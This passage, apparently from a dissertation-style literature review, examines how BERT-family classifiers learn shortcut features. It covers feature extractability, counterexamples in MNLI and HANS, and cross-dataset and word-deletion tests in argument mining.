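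Researchers generated data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was no more reliable, then amplified the shortcut. They also computed how much the statistically optimal classifier would use each feature. Networks with nonlinear hidden layers used the shortcut more than this optimum, while linear models stayed much closer to it. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and 64 times as large as the core feature, the networks' excess use of it grew as the researchers added layers.

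A theorem for very wide two-layer networks points the same way. By their measure of sensitivity, linear networks have no bias towards available features. Networks with ReLU units, a standard nonlinear component, lean towards the more available feature whenever

a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

where a is a feature's size and μ grows with its predictivity (μ is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time). A cue three times as large as the core feature needs a μ of only 0.43 to win, which corresponds to being right about 67% of the time. The derivation uses several approximations, so this figure is only an illustration.

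The worked example, a linear model with two features, shows how a cue gets ahead, but these results show that it understates how long the cue can stay ahead in a deep network. The experiments of Hermann and colleagues used vectors and images, not text. Availability is also hard to isolate in practice. According to *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rises with the shortcut's correlation with the label, and the measure can miss a shortcut that a network learns after another one.

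### What pretraining makes easy to extract

Because pretraining has already shaped BERT's vectors, the counterpart of a feature's size is how easily a classifier can read the feature from them. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, call this extractability. They measure it by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's values to a receiver who already has the model's representations. This number is low when a classifier learns the feature quickly and accurately.

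The task was to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In the training data, a target feature, such as agreement between subject and verb, always determined the label. A spurious feature, such as sentence length or an opening word like "often", accompanied the target. The experiment used 20 such pairs of features, with about 2,000 training sentences each. Counterexamples, which had the spurious feature but not the target, replaced between 0% and 50% of the sentences. The measure for each pair was the lowest share of counterexamples at which the fine-tuned model solved the task almost perfectly.

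Lovering and colleagues found that the easier the target feature was to extract relative to the spurious one, the fewer counterexamples a model needed to learn the right rule. The Spearman correlation between relative ease of extraction and counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa (a version of BERT pretrained on ten times as much text), −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. BERT and T5 could learn every target in isolation, so when they failed, it was because the easier spurious feature had kept them from learning the harder target. In some pairs the target was the easier feature, and models learned the right rule without any counterexamples. The study did not manipulate extractability, so the correlation does not establish that extractability causes a model to use one feature over the other. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable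 Features* (2023) reports the same bias in models trained with rewards instead of labels.

Pretraining can therefore discourage shortcuts as well as encourage them. Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on data that fitted a grammatical rule and a surface rule equally well. The models preferred the grammatical rule only after abundant pretraining. A network that starts from random weights, like most of those in the toy studies, starts without this preference.

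### Counterexamples in real training data

In the worked example, nearly all the correction came from the counterexamples. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found that counterexamples have a similar role in fine-tuning. The study used MNLI, a collection of 393,000 sentence pairs in which the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second. If every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, the answer is usually yes, but MNLI contains 727 such pairs, about 0.2% of the data, where it is not.

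Tu and colleagues used HANS, a test set on which the overlap rule fails, to see whether models had learned more than word overlap. BERT without pretraining scored 49.9%, which is chance. Pretrained BERT scored 62.5%, and the large version of RoBERTa 77.1%. They then sorted the non-entailment pairs by overlap and deleted more and more of them from the training data, starting with those that had the most overlap. When the deletions reached 6.4%, most of the pretrained models were close to chance. Deleting the same number of random examples did no harm. The pretrained models had generalised from a few exceptions to the overlap rule in the training data, which the model without pretraining could not do.

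BERT also took longer to learn the exceptions, as the arithmetic predicts. Its accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs levelled off after three to five passes through the training data, but its accuracy on the exceptions kept improving until about the tenth. A researcher who stops training when the benchmark score stops rising will therefore stop before the model has finished learning the exceptions.

The benefit of pretraining depends on what the exceptions require. In a second task, paraphrase recognition, the training data contained 247 pairs with the same words but different meanings. Pretraining brought little improvement on a test set of such pairs, and no model scored above 43%. The test sentences were longer and more complex than those in HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained models on nearly 12,000 of these pairs, accuracy rose slowly to around 90%, whereas with the same number of HANS examples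 it soon reached 100%. Arguments may resemble the harder paraphrase pairs, since one statement can support another in many ways, often without a marker.

### When the heuristics appear in BERT

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, looked for when overlap rules appear inside the model. They fine-tuned separate copies of BERT-large on MNLI samples of different sizes, for five passes each. They then trained a logistic regression probe to predict the correct labels from the vectors at layer 23 of 24, once for MNLI pairs and once for HANS pairs. If the vectors reflect an overlap rule, the probe should do worse on HANS.

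| Fine-tuning examples | Probe accuracy, MNLI | Probe accuracy, HANS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 25 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 8,000 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 16,000 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 8,000 MNLI + 8,000 HANS | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The gap opens somewhere between 1,000 and 8,000 examples. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux conclude that pretrained BERT lacks the heuristics and that fine-tuning introduces them. The claim about pretrained BERT is less certain, because a probe that barely beats chance on either set could easily miss a heuristic. A stronger pretrained model, DeBERTa, gave 0.68 and 0.70, which supports their reading. They also argue that reliance on the heuristics grows with sample size, but at this layer the gap is no wider at 16,000 examples than at 8,000. They could not fully explain the dip on HANS at 8,000, which is smaller at layer 24.

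Larger samples also meant more training steps, so the table does not separate the effect of more data from the effect of longer training. If MNLI has only 727 full-overlap exceptions, a sample of 16,000 pairs would contain a few dozen at most. The mixed sample, which had thousands of these exceptions, shows no gap.

The model trained on 16,000 MNLI pairs answered HANS questions at chance level, yet the supervised probe reached 0.72 on its vectors. The vectors still held some of the information needed for the right answer, but the model's output did not use it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, had found similarly that training other networks suppressed the features they did not use, but that a probe could often still partly recover those features. A second probe, which Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux trained without labels, stayed near chance on HANS,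 so the supervised probe may have computed some of the answer itself.

### From toy models to fine-tuned transformers

The order of learning in the worked example carries over best to fine-tuned transformers, which first fit the examples that a cue explains and later fit the exceptions. How many exceptions they need before they rely on the better feature depends on how easily they can extract it. Shah and colleagues observed total neglect of complex features, but this does not generally carry over, since RoBERTa scores 77.1% on HANS. The proofs cover shallow or linearised networks with one or two informative features, whereas fine-tuning adjusts every layer of a network whose inputs contain thousands of overlapping cues.

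In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) left DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT, unchanged and trained only a linear output layer on its vectors, which is close to logistic regression on real text. They made shortcuts correlate with the labels of book reviews, news articles and film plots, then reversed the correlation in the test data. In all nine set-ups, standard training scored 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points lower on the reversed data than invariant risk minimisation, a method that penalises unstable features. In some of the set-ups, they corrupted 20% of the labels, which made the text less reliable and the shortcut more useful by comparison.

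For argument mining, the theory predicts shortcut learning where a topic word is easy to extract, the link between claim and reason is hard to extract, and counterexamples are rare. The first condition almost certainly holds, because the word is in the input. The second could be measured with the method of Lovering and colleagues, by comparing how many bits are needed to extract "mentions guns" and "gives a reason" from BERT's vectors. The third varies by dataset. AEC's labels seem to record the presence of five phrases, and if so, it can have no counterexamples for those phrases.

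## Testing models on datasets they were not trained on

When a dataset is split at random, the same cues predict the labels in both the training and test sets, so detecting a shortcut requires sentences from elsewhere. In argument mining, the obvious source is another team's dataset. A classifier that has learned to recognise arguments should still do fairly well on it, whereas one that relies on the vocabulary or phrasing of its training dataset should fail.

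### Claims across domains, arguments across topics

Daxenberger, Eger and colleagues (2017), in *What is the Essence of a Claim?*, ran an early test of this kind on six datasets in which annotators had marked claims. The texts were student essays, short "microtexts", online comments, Wikipedia talk pages, web debates, and a mixture of genres such as editorials and parliamentary records. This was before BERT, so they used small neural networks and logistic regression with hand-made features. One of their best systems, a convolutional network, averaged a macro F1 of 0.66 when trained and tested on the same dataset, and 0.55 when trained on one dataset and tested on another. Random guessing gave 0.50. Scores fell most on the datasets that had been easiest, such as the student essays, where the network's score fell from 0.74 to an average of 0.54.

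Daxenberger and colleagues examined individual predictions to find out why some training sets transferred better than others, and found that the word "should" mattered a great deal. About half of the claims in the microtexts contain it. A rule that labels every sentence containing "should" as a claim scores 0.76 there, compared with 0.80 for the best trained system. They concluded that the essence of a claim in these six datasets is "not much more than a few lexical clues".

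The word "should" is a surface cue that helps a model transfer because several datasets share it. A high transfer score is therefore evidence against reliance on cues found only in the training data, but the model may still depend on cues that the training and test datasets share.

Daxenberger and colleagues also checked whether models transferred better between datasets with similar vocabularies. They compared the 500 most frequent words in each pair of datasets and found no significant effect for any of their 15 systems. We might expect an effect if topic words drove the predictions, but this measure could easily miss a similarity in topic because the most frequent words of a corpus include most of its function words.

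The six datasets differed in topic, genre and definition at once. Stab, Miller and Gurevych (2018), in *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks*, kept the definition fixed and changed the topic. They built the UKP corpus, trained networks on seven of its eight topics, and tested them on the eighth. F1 was 0.11 lower on average than when the networks trained on the test topic, even though the seven topics supplied about seven times as much training data.

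The score of the network that did best on new topics fell from 0.74 to 0.66, mainly because it missed more arguments. Its recall dropped from 0.79 to 0.52, while its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.75. Stab and colleagues examined 100 of the missed arguments and found that 61 did not mention the topic explicitly. For instance, the network did not connect cloning with shorter waiting lists for organs. When they added sentences on the test topic to the training data, recall rose and precision fell. They concluded that as soon as topical information is available, the networks rely more on it and less on features common to all arguments.

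*Empirical Study of the Model Generalization for Argument Mining* (Alhamzeh, Egyed-Zsigmond and colleagues, 2022) tested models, including the transformer DistilBERT, across domains and topics. An ensemble of several models was more stable than DistilBERT in most cases. Identifying arguments seemed to transfer more easily than sorting their parts into types.

### The design of the transfer matrix

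Feger and colleagues extended these tests to the 17 datasets whose vocabularies they had compared. They split each dataset's balanced sample of 1,700 sentences into 1,020 for training, 340 for choosing settings and 340 for testing. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and WRAP, a model related to BERT with extra pretraining on the structure of arguments in tweets. They trained each model on one dataset at a time and then tested it on all 17.

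For each model, this gives a matrix with 17 rows for the training sets and 17 columns for the test sets. The 17 cells on the diagonal contain ordinary benchmark scores, and the other 272 contain transfer scores. Feger and colleagues ran each experiment three times, with new samples and new random starting weights each time, and the results did not differ significantly.

Feger and colleagues chose the training settings by performance on the target dataset's development set, so even the transfer tests used some labelled target data. Each cell of the published matrix also shows only the best of the four models' scores. Someone applying a single model to unlabelled text should therefore expect lower performance.

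Balancing the labels makes the cells comparable, but it also makes the task easier than it is in practice. Models trained on VACC, a collection of online debates about vaccination, score 0.79 on CE, the Wikipedia corpus. If one of these models labelled 79% of each class correctly on the full corpus, where fewer than 2% of sentences are arguments, only about 6% of the sentences it flagged would be arguments.

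### What the matrix contains

Models trained and tested on the same dataset score 0.79 on average. When they are tested on a different dataset, the average is 0.62, even with the best model chosen for each pair of datasets. Of these transfer scores, 97% are below 0.79, 62% are below 0.65, and 8% are below 0.5. Across all pairs, including those where the training and test datasets are the same, WRAP averages 0.61, BERT 0.58, RoBERTa 0.57 and DistilBERT 0.56. Only WRAP's lead over the others is statistically significant.

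The full matrix in Feger's dissertation has just eight transfer scores above 0.79. Seven of them belong to WRAP on TACO, the Twitter dataset. The extra pretraining had aimed at TACO's own categories, so TACO was hardly unfamiliar to WRAP. The eighth is the first row of this table:

| Training set | Test set | Transfer score | Test set's own benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCIARK (abstracts on sustainable development) | ABSTRCT (medical abstracts) | 0.82 | 0.89 |
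| UKP (mixed sources) | ABSTRCT | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| WTP (Wikipedia talk pages) | ARGUMINSCI (computer graphics papers) | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| USELEC (presidential debates) | FINARG (company earnings calls) | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| PE (student essays) | AEC (online debate) | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| PE | ARGUMINSCI | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| UKP | FINARG | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| AEC | SCIARK | 0.36 | 0.83 |

SCIARK and ABSTRCT both consist of scientific writing, partly from the same medical database, and both have labels for claims. SCIARK's creators also had transfer to ABSTRCT in mind. But this kind of similarity does not guarantee that a model trained on one dataset will work on another. Feger and colleagues class both PE (student essays) and ARGUMINSCI (computer graphics papers) as academic and claim-based, yet transfer scores between them are below 0.5 in both directions. A model trained on Wikipedia talk pages does far better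 on ARGUMINSCI than one trained on PE.

Transfer can also work in only one direction. Models trained on WTP reach 0.76 on ARGUMINSCI, but models trained on ARGUMINSCI reach only 0.56 on WTP. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors of AI-written Chinese text, explains that in a matrix of such results, a row shows how well a training set transfers and a column shows how hard a test set is. A detector trained on literature averaged 85% accuracy on other kinds of text, while detectors trained on those other kinds averaged only 78% on literature.

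AEC is the most extreme case. Its labels seem to record whether a sentence contains one of five phrases, such as "if" or "but", and BERT scores 0.96 on it. Models trained on AEC average 0.46 on the other datasets, never exceed 0.56, and produce 11 of the 20 transfer scores below 0.5. Models trained on the other datasets score between 0.55 and 0.63 on AEC.

A model that only searched for the five phrases would produce scores like these. If one in ten arguments and one in ten non-arguments in another dataset contained such a phrase, the model would correctly label 10 of 100 arguments and mislabel 10 of 100 non-arguments. F1 would be 0.17 for arguments and 0.64 for non-arguments, so macro F1 would be 0.40. Of the 16 actual scores, 11 are between 0.36 and 0.46.

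### Training on sixteen datasets at once

A classifier trained on one dataset has no way to tell which regularities are local to it. Feger and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which the models trained on 16 datasets together and took the test of the one left out. RoBERTa, BERT and DistilBERT averaged 0.65, 0.64 and 0.63, and WRAP averaged 0.66. The table gives the best of the four models in each case:

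| Test set | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the best single other dataset | Trained on the other 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACQUA | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| WEBIS | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| ABSTRCT | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| ARGUMINSCI | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| CE | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| CMV | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| FINARG | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| IAM | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| PE | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
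| SCIARK | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| USELEC | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| VACC | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| WTP | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| AFS | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| UKP | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| AEC | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| TACO | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

Training on the 16 datasets together gives higher averages than the pairwise tests, but it does not beat the best single training dataset on any test set. That comparison is somewhat unfair, since nobody would know in advance which single dataset to choose. Daxenberger and colleagues had similarly found that a mixture of their six datasets did about as well as a suitable single source.

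The gap between the first and last columns ranges from 0.02 for FINARG to 0.39 for AEC. As in 2017, low benchmark scores leave little room for a drop. After AEC, the gap is largest for ARGUMINSCI and AFS. AFS covers only three topics, so topic nouns may have raised its benchmark score without helping models trained on other datasets. On ABSTRCT, by contrast, models trained on SCIARK achieve most of its high benchmark score.

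*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) brings 33 argumentation datasets into a single format to test how well large language models generalise across 46 tasks.

### A correct model of a different definition

The transfer scores show that these classifiers have not learned something that works across the 17 datasets. This doesn't prove that they learned shortcuts, because the datasets use different definitions of an argument. "The death penalty should be abandoned everywhere" is labeled a claim in the microtexts that Daxenberger and colleagues studied. In UKP, a sentence that calls for scrapping federal wage standards and leaving minimum wages to the states is labeled a non-argument, because it takes a position without giving evidence or reasoning. A model that had learned either definition perfectly would make mistakes on the other dataset.

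Some labels are hard to reconcile with any definition of a claim. Daxenberger and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen claims from each of their datasets. In the online comments, the claims included the single word "Bastard." and a recipe for a casserole. A claim in that corpus is loosely defined as a subjective statement that invites the question of why the speaker is making it.

A difference in definition can lower a classifier's score even if the classifier has learned nothing spurious. Suppose a classifier detects claims perfectly and is tested on 100 arguments and 100 non-arguments from a dataset that requires an argument to include a reason as well as a claim. If 40 of the non-arguments are claims without reasons, the classifier finds all 100 arguments but mislabels those 40, and its macro F1 is 0.79. To bring the score down to 0.62, the average in the matrix, 67 of the 100 non-arguments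 would have to be claims without reasons. Real classifiers make other mistakes too, so a smaller mismatch would be enough to lower their scores to that level. Differences in definition could easily account for a moderate drop, but they would have to be large to account for the typical drop by themselves.

If differing definitions were the main obstacle, models should transfer better between datasets that share a definition of an argument. The 110 transfers among the eleven claim-based datasets average 0.65, compared with 0.61 for all other transfers. This advantage is small, given that models average 0.77 on these eleven datasets' own benchmarks. But the datasets' creators used "claim" to mean different things, so this comparison does not hold the definition constant. In the cross-topic tests by Stab and colleagues, the definition stayed the same and scores still fell by 0.11.

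Evidence from a related task also suggests that differing definitions are only part of the problem. *Towards a Holistic View on Argument Quality Prediction* (2022) examines models that rate how good an argument is. The models transferred fairly well between datasets with different notions of quality, as long as the texts came from the same kind of source. Changing the source reduced performance more. On one set of crowdsourced arguments, predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.39 when the training data were also crowdsourced, but at only 0.08 and 0.03 when the training data came from debate websites.

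To isolate the effect of the definition, researchers would have to give annotators the same sentences with different definitions. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) does this for news articles by randomly assigning each participant one of six definitions of a type of bias. The 17 argument datasets don't allow this comparison because their sentences differ as well as their labels.

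Experts can disagree about labels even when they share a definition. Two fully briefed experts labelled 1,600 UKP sentences as supporting, opposing or no argument, and agreed on 86% of them. Some of the errors models make on any of these test sets will therefore be on sentences whose labels are disputable.

### Small samples and changes of genre

Each model in the pairwise tests was trained on 1,020 sentences. That was enough to average 0.79 on the home dataset, so sample size cannot explain the whole drop. It may still contribute if a model can learn a cue from a small sample but needs more sentences to learn when the cue fails. If exceptions to a cue were as rare as exceptions to the word-overlap rule are in MNLI, 1,020 sentences would include only two. Feger and colleagues also trained for only three passes through the data, and BERT kept learning the MNLI exceptions long after that point.

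In the 2017 experiments, the convolutional network trained on the corpus of web debates, which contained only 211 claims, found no claims in three of the five other datasets. Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2022) are more optimistic about small samples. In *Diversity Over Size*, they reached 95% of the best performance with at least 85% less training data, but they composed the samples carefully and used a model pretrained on related tasks. Feger and colleagues drew their samples at random within each label, and three of their four models had no such pretraining.

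The test samples are also small. With 340 sentences, a score of about 0.70 has a standard error of roughly 0.025 in a single run. Gaps of 0.3 or more are far too large to be noise, but a difference of 0.02 between two cells could be noise, even after three repetitions.

Datasets that differ in topic and definition usually differ in genre too. If a model is trained on presidential debates and tested on medical abstracts, the test texts have longer words, more numbers and fewer first-person statements. The model could fail because it relied on topic words, or because it learned only how people argue in speech and not how scientists argue in print. Only the reliance on topic words would be a shortcut in the sense used here, but either problem would lower the same score.

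For these reasons, *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), a study of fake news and sarcasm detection, recommends combining a cross-dataset test with an experiment that controls the suspected cue. The cue was text length in that study and would be content words in argument mining.

### Missed arguments and false alarms

In the transfer experiments, the models missed arguments more often than they mistook non-arguments for arguments. Half of the test sentences were arguments. Averaged over the models, they correctly identified 56% of the arguments and 74% of the non-arguments. Missed arguments made up 22% of all test sentences, and false alarms made up 13%.

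Feger and colleagues attribute this imbalance to differences in how the datasets define an argument, but differences in breadth alone would not produce it. A model trained on a narrow definition should miss arguments in a broader dataset, and a model trained on a broad definition should raise false alarms in a narrower one. The matrix includes both directions for every pair of datasets, so the two kinds of error should roughly balance out.

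The imbalance could arise because the datasets define arguments differently, so that each contains few sentences of the kind that models trained on the others learned to call arguments. It could also arise because the models learned cues that are rare in other datasets and label a sentence "non-argument" whenever those cues are missing, as the phrase rule does for AEC. Stab and colleagues observed a similar increase in missed arguments when only the topic changed, so the increase can occur without a difference in definition.

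### Whether one test predicts another

Many studies of generalisation use just one additional test set. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) investigated whether success on one such set predicts success on others. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 language models, with between 2.7 and 32 billion parameters, on at most 128 sentence pairs from SNLI or MNLI. At several points during training, they tested each model on its training dataset and seven others.

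Scores on any two test sets tend to rise together during training, simply because the model is getting better at the task. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues fitted a curve *f* that predicts the score *s* on each outside test set *d* from the score on the training dataset's own test. They kept the part that the curve did not predict:

e_d = s_d − f_d(s_in)

They then correlated these remainders for each pair of test sets, which gives a partial correlation. A positive value means that a model that does better than expected on one set tends to do so on the other.

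The correlations between accuracies on different test sets followed no general pattern. The same two test sets could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and neither model size nor training data explained the differences. Accuracy also varied widely. After training on SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7%, which is chance, on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning. After training on MNLI, it beat the largest OLMo2 model by 21 points on SciTail, a set of science questions, but lost to it by 18 points on PAWS, so testing on only one of these sets would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

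The study covers a single task, and its few-shot fine-tuning method adjusts only a small number of added weights, so the result may not hold for BERT trained in the usual way. But scores in the argument-mining matrix vary in a similar way. Models trained on UKP reach 0.78 on medical abstracts and 0.44 on earnings calls, so a study that used only one of these as an outside test would have reached a conclusion about whether models learn a general notion of argument from UKP that depended on which one it used.

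## Deleting words to see what the models need

Cross-dataset tests usually change the topic, the genre and the definition of an argument at once. A deletion test changes less. Researchers remove one class of words from the text, keep the labels, and measure how much performance remains. In argument mining, Jakobsen and colleagues removed content words to see how well models could do with function words, and Feger and colleagues did the reverse.

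### Which words the predictions depend on

Jakobsen and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on seven of the eight UKP topics and tested it on the remaining one, holding out each topic in turn. They used three labels (argument for, argument against, no argument) and five random seeds. Macro F1 averaged 0.642, slightly above the best earlier result of 0.633. A model that also trained on the test topic scored 0.665, so withholding a topic lowered the score by only about 0.02. BERT had evidently learned something that carried over between topics, but these scores don't show what it was.

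Before deleting anything, they used LIME, an attribution method that assigns each input word a share of the responsibility for a prediction. LIME creates variants of a sentence, 500 in this case, by leaving out words at random, and records the classifier's output for each. It then fits a linear model that predicts those outputs from which words are present, with more emphasis on variants close to the original. A word's weight in the linear model is its attribution. LIME amounts to a small deletion test on every sentence with the classifier held fixed, so its results concern the words that particular model uses.

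A linear model can't represent interactions between words. Suppose a sentence contains "guns" and "criminals". A lenient classifier gives the label "argument" a probability of 0.9 if either word is present and 0.1 if both are missing. A strict classifier gives 0.9 only if both are present and 0.1 otherwise. If LIME samples the four combinations equally often and weights them equally, each word gets a weight of 0.4 for both classifiers. But deleting "guns" from the full sentence leaves the lenient classifier's probability at 0.9 and lowers the strict classifier's to 0.1. This limitation is serious for arguments, since the effect of "because" should depend on what it connects.

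Jakobsen and colleagues also note that LIME's weights can vary from run to run, that they depend on how strongly the method favours variants close to the original, and that they become less stable as the number of words grows. They argue that these problems should have little effect on totals over hundreds of sentences. Adding up many sentences reduces random error, but it does not correct a consistent bias, such as the one caused by the linear model.

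They added up each word's weights over the development sentences of the held-out topic and sorted the 20 highest-ranking words per topic into four categories. The published lists contain slightly fewer than 20 words for most topics:

| Category | Examples | Words listed, all topics |
|---|---|---|
| Topic words | "guns", "uniforms" | 53 |
| Stance words | "murder", "uncomfortable" | 32 |
| Argument words | "if", "would" | 19 |
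| Other | "the", "is" | 46 |

Topic words make up 53 of the 150 entries in the lists of top 20 words, or 35%, not the 62.5% that Jakobsen and colleagues report. Their figure may be a share of topics rather than of words, since topic words are the largest category for five of the eight topics, which is 62.5%. The lower figure weakens the claim that the models rely mostly on topic words. Still, topic words outnumber argument words by almost three to one, and the list for gun control has no argument words.

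The ranking favours frequent words, because a word's total grows each time it occurs. When Jakobsen and colleagues corrected for frequency, rare stance words rose to the top, many topic words stayed there for every topic except cloning, and argument words almost disappeared. Each total also combines the word's weights towards whichever label the model predicted, so "marijuana" could rank high partly because it pushed some sentences towards "no argument".

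The topic words in these lists come from topics that the models had not trained on, so a model trained on the other seven topics is unlikely to have learned from their labels that "uniforms" indicates an argument. The model may give the word weight because it trained on similar words, since pretraining gives related words related vectors. Or it may have learned a broader rule, that a sentence naming the subject of a controversy is probably an argument. That rule would fit earlier cross-topic tests by Stab and colleagues, where most of the missed arguments they examined did not mention the topic explicitly. It would still be a shortcut, but unlike the link between Spielberg and favourable film reviews, it would not depend on particular words.

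Jakobsen and colleagues also calculated the share of the weight towards the two argument labels that fell on content words, then divided it by the share of content words in the sentence. A score of 1 would mean that content words get weight in proportion to their number. The average was 1.42, so if half the words in a sentence were content words, they would get about 71% of the weight. Function words also mattered. A list of claim indicators, including "because", "therefore" and "should", had significantly higher weights towards the argument labels than towards "no argument".

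Tu and colleagues suggested that training on several tasks at once makes models less sensitive to spurious correlations. Jakobsen and colleagues tried this with three extra datasets, separately and together. The best average rose only from 0.642 to 0.644. The score for content words fell from 1.42 to 1.40, but the drop was not significant. Claim indicators gained weight towards "argument against" but lost weight towards "argument for".

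They then gave their best model 19 short texts, mostly about everyday matters, from exercises for a university course in critical thinking. It got seven wrong. Most errors involved uncontroversial subjects or texts that simply conveyed information. In one case, the model labelled a question about gun control an argument, and "guns" had more weight in that prediction than "if". Nineteen texts are too few to estimate an error rate, but the errors are what we would expect from a model that associates arguments with controversial subjects.

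### Removing the content words

Jakobsen and colleagues replaced every noun, verb and adjective with a marker for an unknown word and trained new models on the result. They would have preferred to remove only the spurious words, but identifying those would have required expensive manual annotation. The sentence "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" would keep roughly "They should", "to" and "more easily". The models could still use the length of the sentence, the order of the function words and the positions of the markers.

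In another version, they restored 67 content words that occur in all eight topics, among them "people", "believe", "support" and "money". The table gives macro F1 for each held-out topic:

| Held-out topic | Whole sentences | Function words | Function words and 67 shared content words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.473 | 0.472 | 0.426 |
| Gun control | 0.593 | 0.452 | 0.469 |
| Death penalty | 0.595 | 0.467 | 0.475 |
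| Nuclear energy | 0.650 | 0.519 | 0.519 |
| School uniforms | 0.698 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| Marijuana | 0.703 | 0.515 | 0.552 |
| Minimum wage | 0.710 | 0.520 | 0.565 |
| Cloning | 0.715 | 0.492 | 0.508 |
| Average | 0.642 | 0.481 | 0.501 |

If random guessing among three labels scores about 0.33, the models trained on function words kept 48% of the above-chance score. Content words therefore contribute a lot to the benchmark result, even when the test topic is new.

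Scores for whole sentences range from 0.473 to 0.715, while scores for function words range only from 0.452 to 0.520, so most of the variation between topics comes from content words. On abortion, whole sentences gave no advantage. Jakobsen and colleagues suspect that some topic words carry over between a few related topics, which would help only on those topics. Shared stance words could have the same effect. But the team found few highly weighted words that topics had in common. Even among the top 200 words for each topic, only "cost" appeared in as many as four of the eight lists.

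Jakobsen and colleagues also tested the UKP models on two datasets further from the training data, IBM's set of Wikipedia sentences on 50 topics and VACC, the collection of online debates about vaccination. For these tests, they merged the two argument labels. On the IBM data, the models trained on function words and the 67 shared words scored 0.670, compared with 0.656 for those trained on whole sentences. On VACC, they scored 0.569, compared with 0.504.

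The difference on the IBM data could easily be due to chance, since the test set has only about 750 sentences. The difference on VACC, which has several thousand test sentences, is much harder to attribute to chance. Around a fifth of VACC's sentences are claims, so flipping a coin would yield a macro F1 of about 0.45. The models trained on whole sentences barely beat that score, and those with the restricted vocabulary beat it by about twice as much.

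A model trained on whole sentences has all the information a restricted model has, so if it does worse on a new dataset, training on the extra words must have hurt its performance. This makes the VACC result more informative than a high score on reduced text alone. But macro F1 also depends on how readily a model assigns the label "argument". UKP requires a reason, while VACC counts any opinionated statement about vaccination as a claim, so a model might do better on VACC by labelling more sentences as arguments, without getting better at telling them from non-arguments. Jakobsen and colleagues also gave no results on these datasets for function words alone, so some of the gain may come from general opinion words such as "believe" and "think".

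They conclude that holding out one topic is too weak a test if the seven training topics resemble it. They recommend testing on less similar topics or reporting the worst result over all pairs of topics.

### Removing the function words

Feger and colleagues removed function words, discourse markers, punctuation and stop words, which are very common words that language software lists for deletion. About half of each sentence disappeared. They give one argument and one non-argument from PE, the student essays:

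| Label | Original | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily. | increase routes people transport easily |
| Non-argument | Should governments spend more money on improving roads and highways? | governments spend money improving roads highways |

The original sentences differ clearly, since one recommends something and the other asks a question. After deletion, the word "should" and the question mark are gone, and a reader would have trouble saying which fragment came from an argument. Feger and colleagues reasoned that a model that depends on how arguments are built should do badly on such fragments. They repeated both of their transfer experiments with the reduced text, the 17-by-17 matrix and the training on 16 datasets with the seventeenth held out:

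| Model | Matrix, whole sentences | Matrix, reduced text | 16 datasets, whole sentences | 16 datasets, reduced text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRAP | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| BERT | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| DistilBERT | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.62 |

Deleting half the words barely changed the performance of three of the four models in the matrix. WRAP, which had extra pretraining on argument structure, declined the most and lost its lead over the others. Feger and colleagues infer that WRAP makes more use of argument structure and that the other models' performance does not depend on it.

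Most cells of the matrix are transfer tests, in which scores were low to begin with. The scores on each model's own dataset are better suited to measuring a loss. With random guessing at 0.5, the share of the above-chance score that remains is

share kept = (after − 0.5) / (before − 0.5)

For ABSTRCT, the medical abstracts, the best model scored 0.89 on whole sentences and the best model on reduced text scored 0.87. The share kept is 0.37/0.39, or 95%. The table gives half of the 17 datasets, again using the best of the four models in each condition:

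| Dataset | Whole sentences | Reduced text | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKP (mixed sources) | 0.79 | 0.78 | 97% |
| ABSTRCT (medical abstracts) | 0.89 | 0.87 | 95% |
| AFS (online debate, three topics) | 0.84 | 0.81 | 91% |
| PE (student essays) | 0.78 | 0.73 | 82% |
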